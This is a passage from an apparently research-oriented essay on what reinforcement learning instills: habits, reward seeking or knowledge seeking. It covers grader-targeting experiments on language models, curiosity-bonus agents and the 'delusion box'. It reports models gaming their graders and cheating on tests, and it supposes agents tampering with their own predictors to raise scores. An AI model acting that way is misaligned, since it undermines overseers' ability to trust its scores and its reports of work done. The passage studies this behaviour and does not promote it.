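|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward, since a fixed habit would not produce a gap of 78 percentage points. The researchers found a similar trend for trivial coding-style choices, though it was weak or uncertain on some tasks. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also review reports that frontier models from several developers have targeted how they are scored instead of the task.

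These results weaken the claim that reward only instills habits, but they do not establish that the models pursue reward for its own sake. A model might please its grader to serve some other goal, such as avoiding modification, and Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish that from pursuing reward for its own sake. A model could also follow a grader's wishes without ever altering the stored reward.

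Metoyer's agents, which had a button that reset their needs, failed in a way that neither account predicts. In the main task, reaching the goal with one or two presses on the way would have earned at least 1.46 in total discounted reward on every layout Metoyer checked, but the trained agents earned about 0.7. They had not formed much of a habit either, since their choices stayed almost random. Where needs grew slowly, they pressed the button on 6 to 10 per cent of steps, compared with 14 per cent for a random policy.

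Metoyer suggests an untested explanation. Random pressing already keeps the needs low and collects nearly all of the available bonus, so the frequent small rewards may mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. Of the 80 agents, 79 reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 2 per cent of training, but most never learned to reach it again. An accessible reward can thus make training fail even when the learner has no preference for it and does not develop a routine for obtaining it.

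### What a curiosity bonus trains

An agent trained on a curiosity bonus does not necessarily want knowledge. If it cannot work out that a display it made itself tells it nothing about the world, it lacks the ideal knowledge seeker's resistance to the delusion box. It may also lack the reward seeker's temptation, because if it never came across a box in training, it would not have learned to favour using one. Its behaviour would depend on what the box resembled. For example, if pressing buttons had often led to new sights, it might press a button on the box.

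Freezing the weights shows how this agent differs from a knowledge seeker. Suppose training stops while the agent is still heading for a particular door because the room behind it has been earning a bonus. Further training would have shifted the policy away from that door once the room became familiar. A frozen policy that sees only the current image will keep choosing the door, however often the agent has been inside. A knowledge seeker would stop choosing it because it would remember the room.

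Gwern's argument also applies here. A network with a memory, trained on thousands of unfamiliar mazes, could learn to search systematically. Even with its weights then frozen, it could explore each new maze this way and leave a room once it had seen what was there. It would look very much like a knowledge seeker. But in its training mazes, seeing new things, earning the bonus and learning about the maze would nearly always have happened together, so its behaviour could depend on any of the three.

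The delusion box would distinguish these possibilities. A network that sought knowledge of the maze would ignore the box, while one that sought new sights would use it to show an endless film. A network that sought the bonus would use the box only if the film raised the bonus, and would tamper with the predictor if that raised it more. Giving the network its past bonuses as input would probably make this last outcome more likely, since the network could then learn to track them, as the lever network tracks its rewards.

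Nobody appears to have tested which of these a curiosity bonus produces. Højmark and colleagues' method suggests a test for language models trained on a novelty bonus. Researchers could train two copies of a model on documents that make opposite claims about which style of solution the novelty measure scores highly, then see whether each copy changes its style to match. If neither changed, and both remembered what the documents said, that would count against the idea that they were aiming for a high novelty score.

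Turner's exception for AIXI matters for curious agents that plan. Joseph and colleagues' agent chooses actions by how much disagreement among its predictors it expects them to resolve, which makes it closer than a purely trained policy to the theory's knowledge seeker. With a good enough model, it could foresee that watching a film it had chosen would teach it nothing about the maze. It could also foresee that scrambling its predictors would raise its score, if the model also covered the memory that holds them and the agent scored each future step by the predictors it would have by then.
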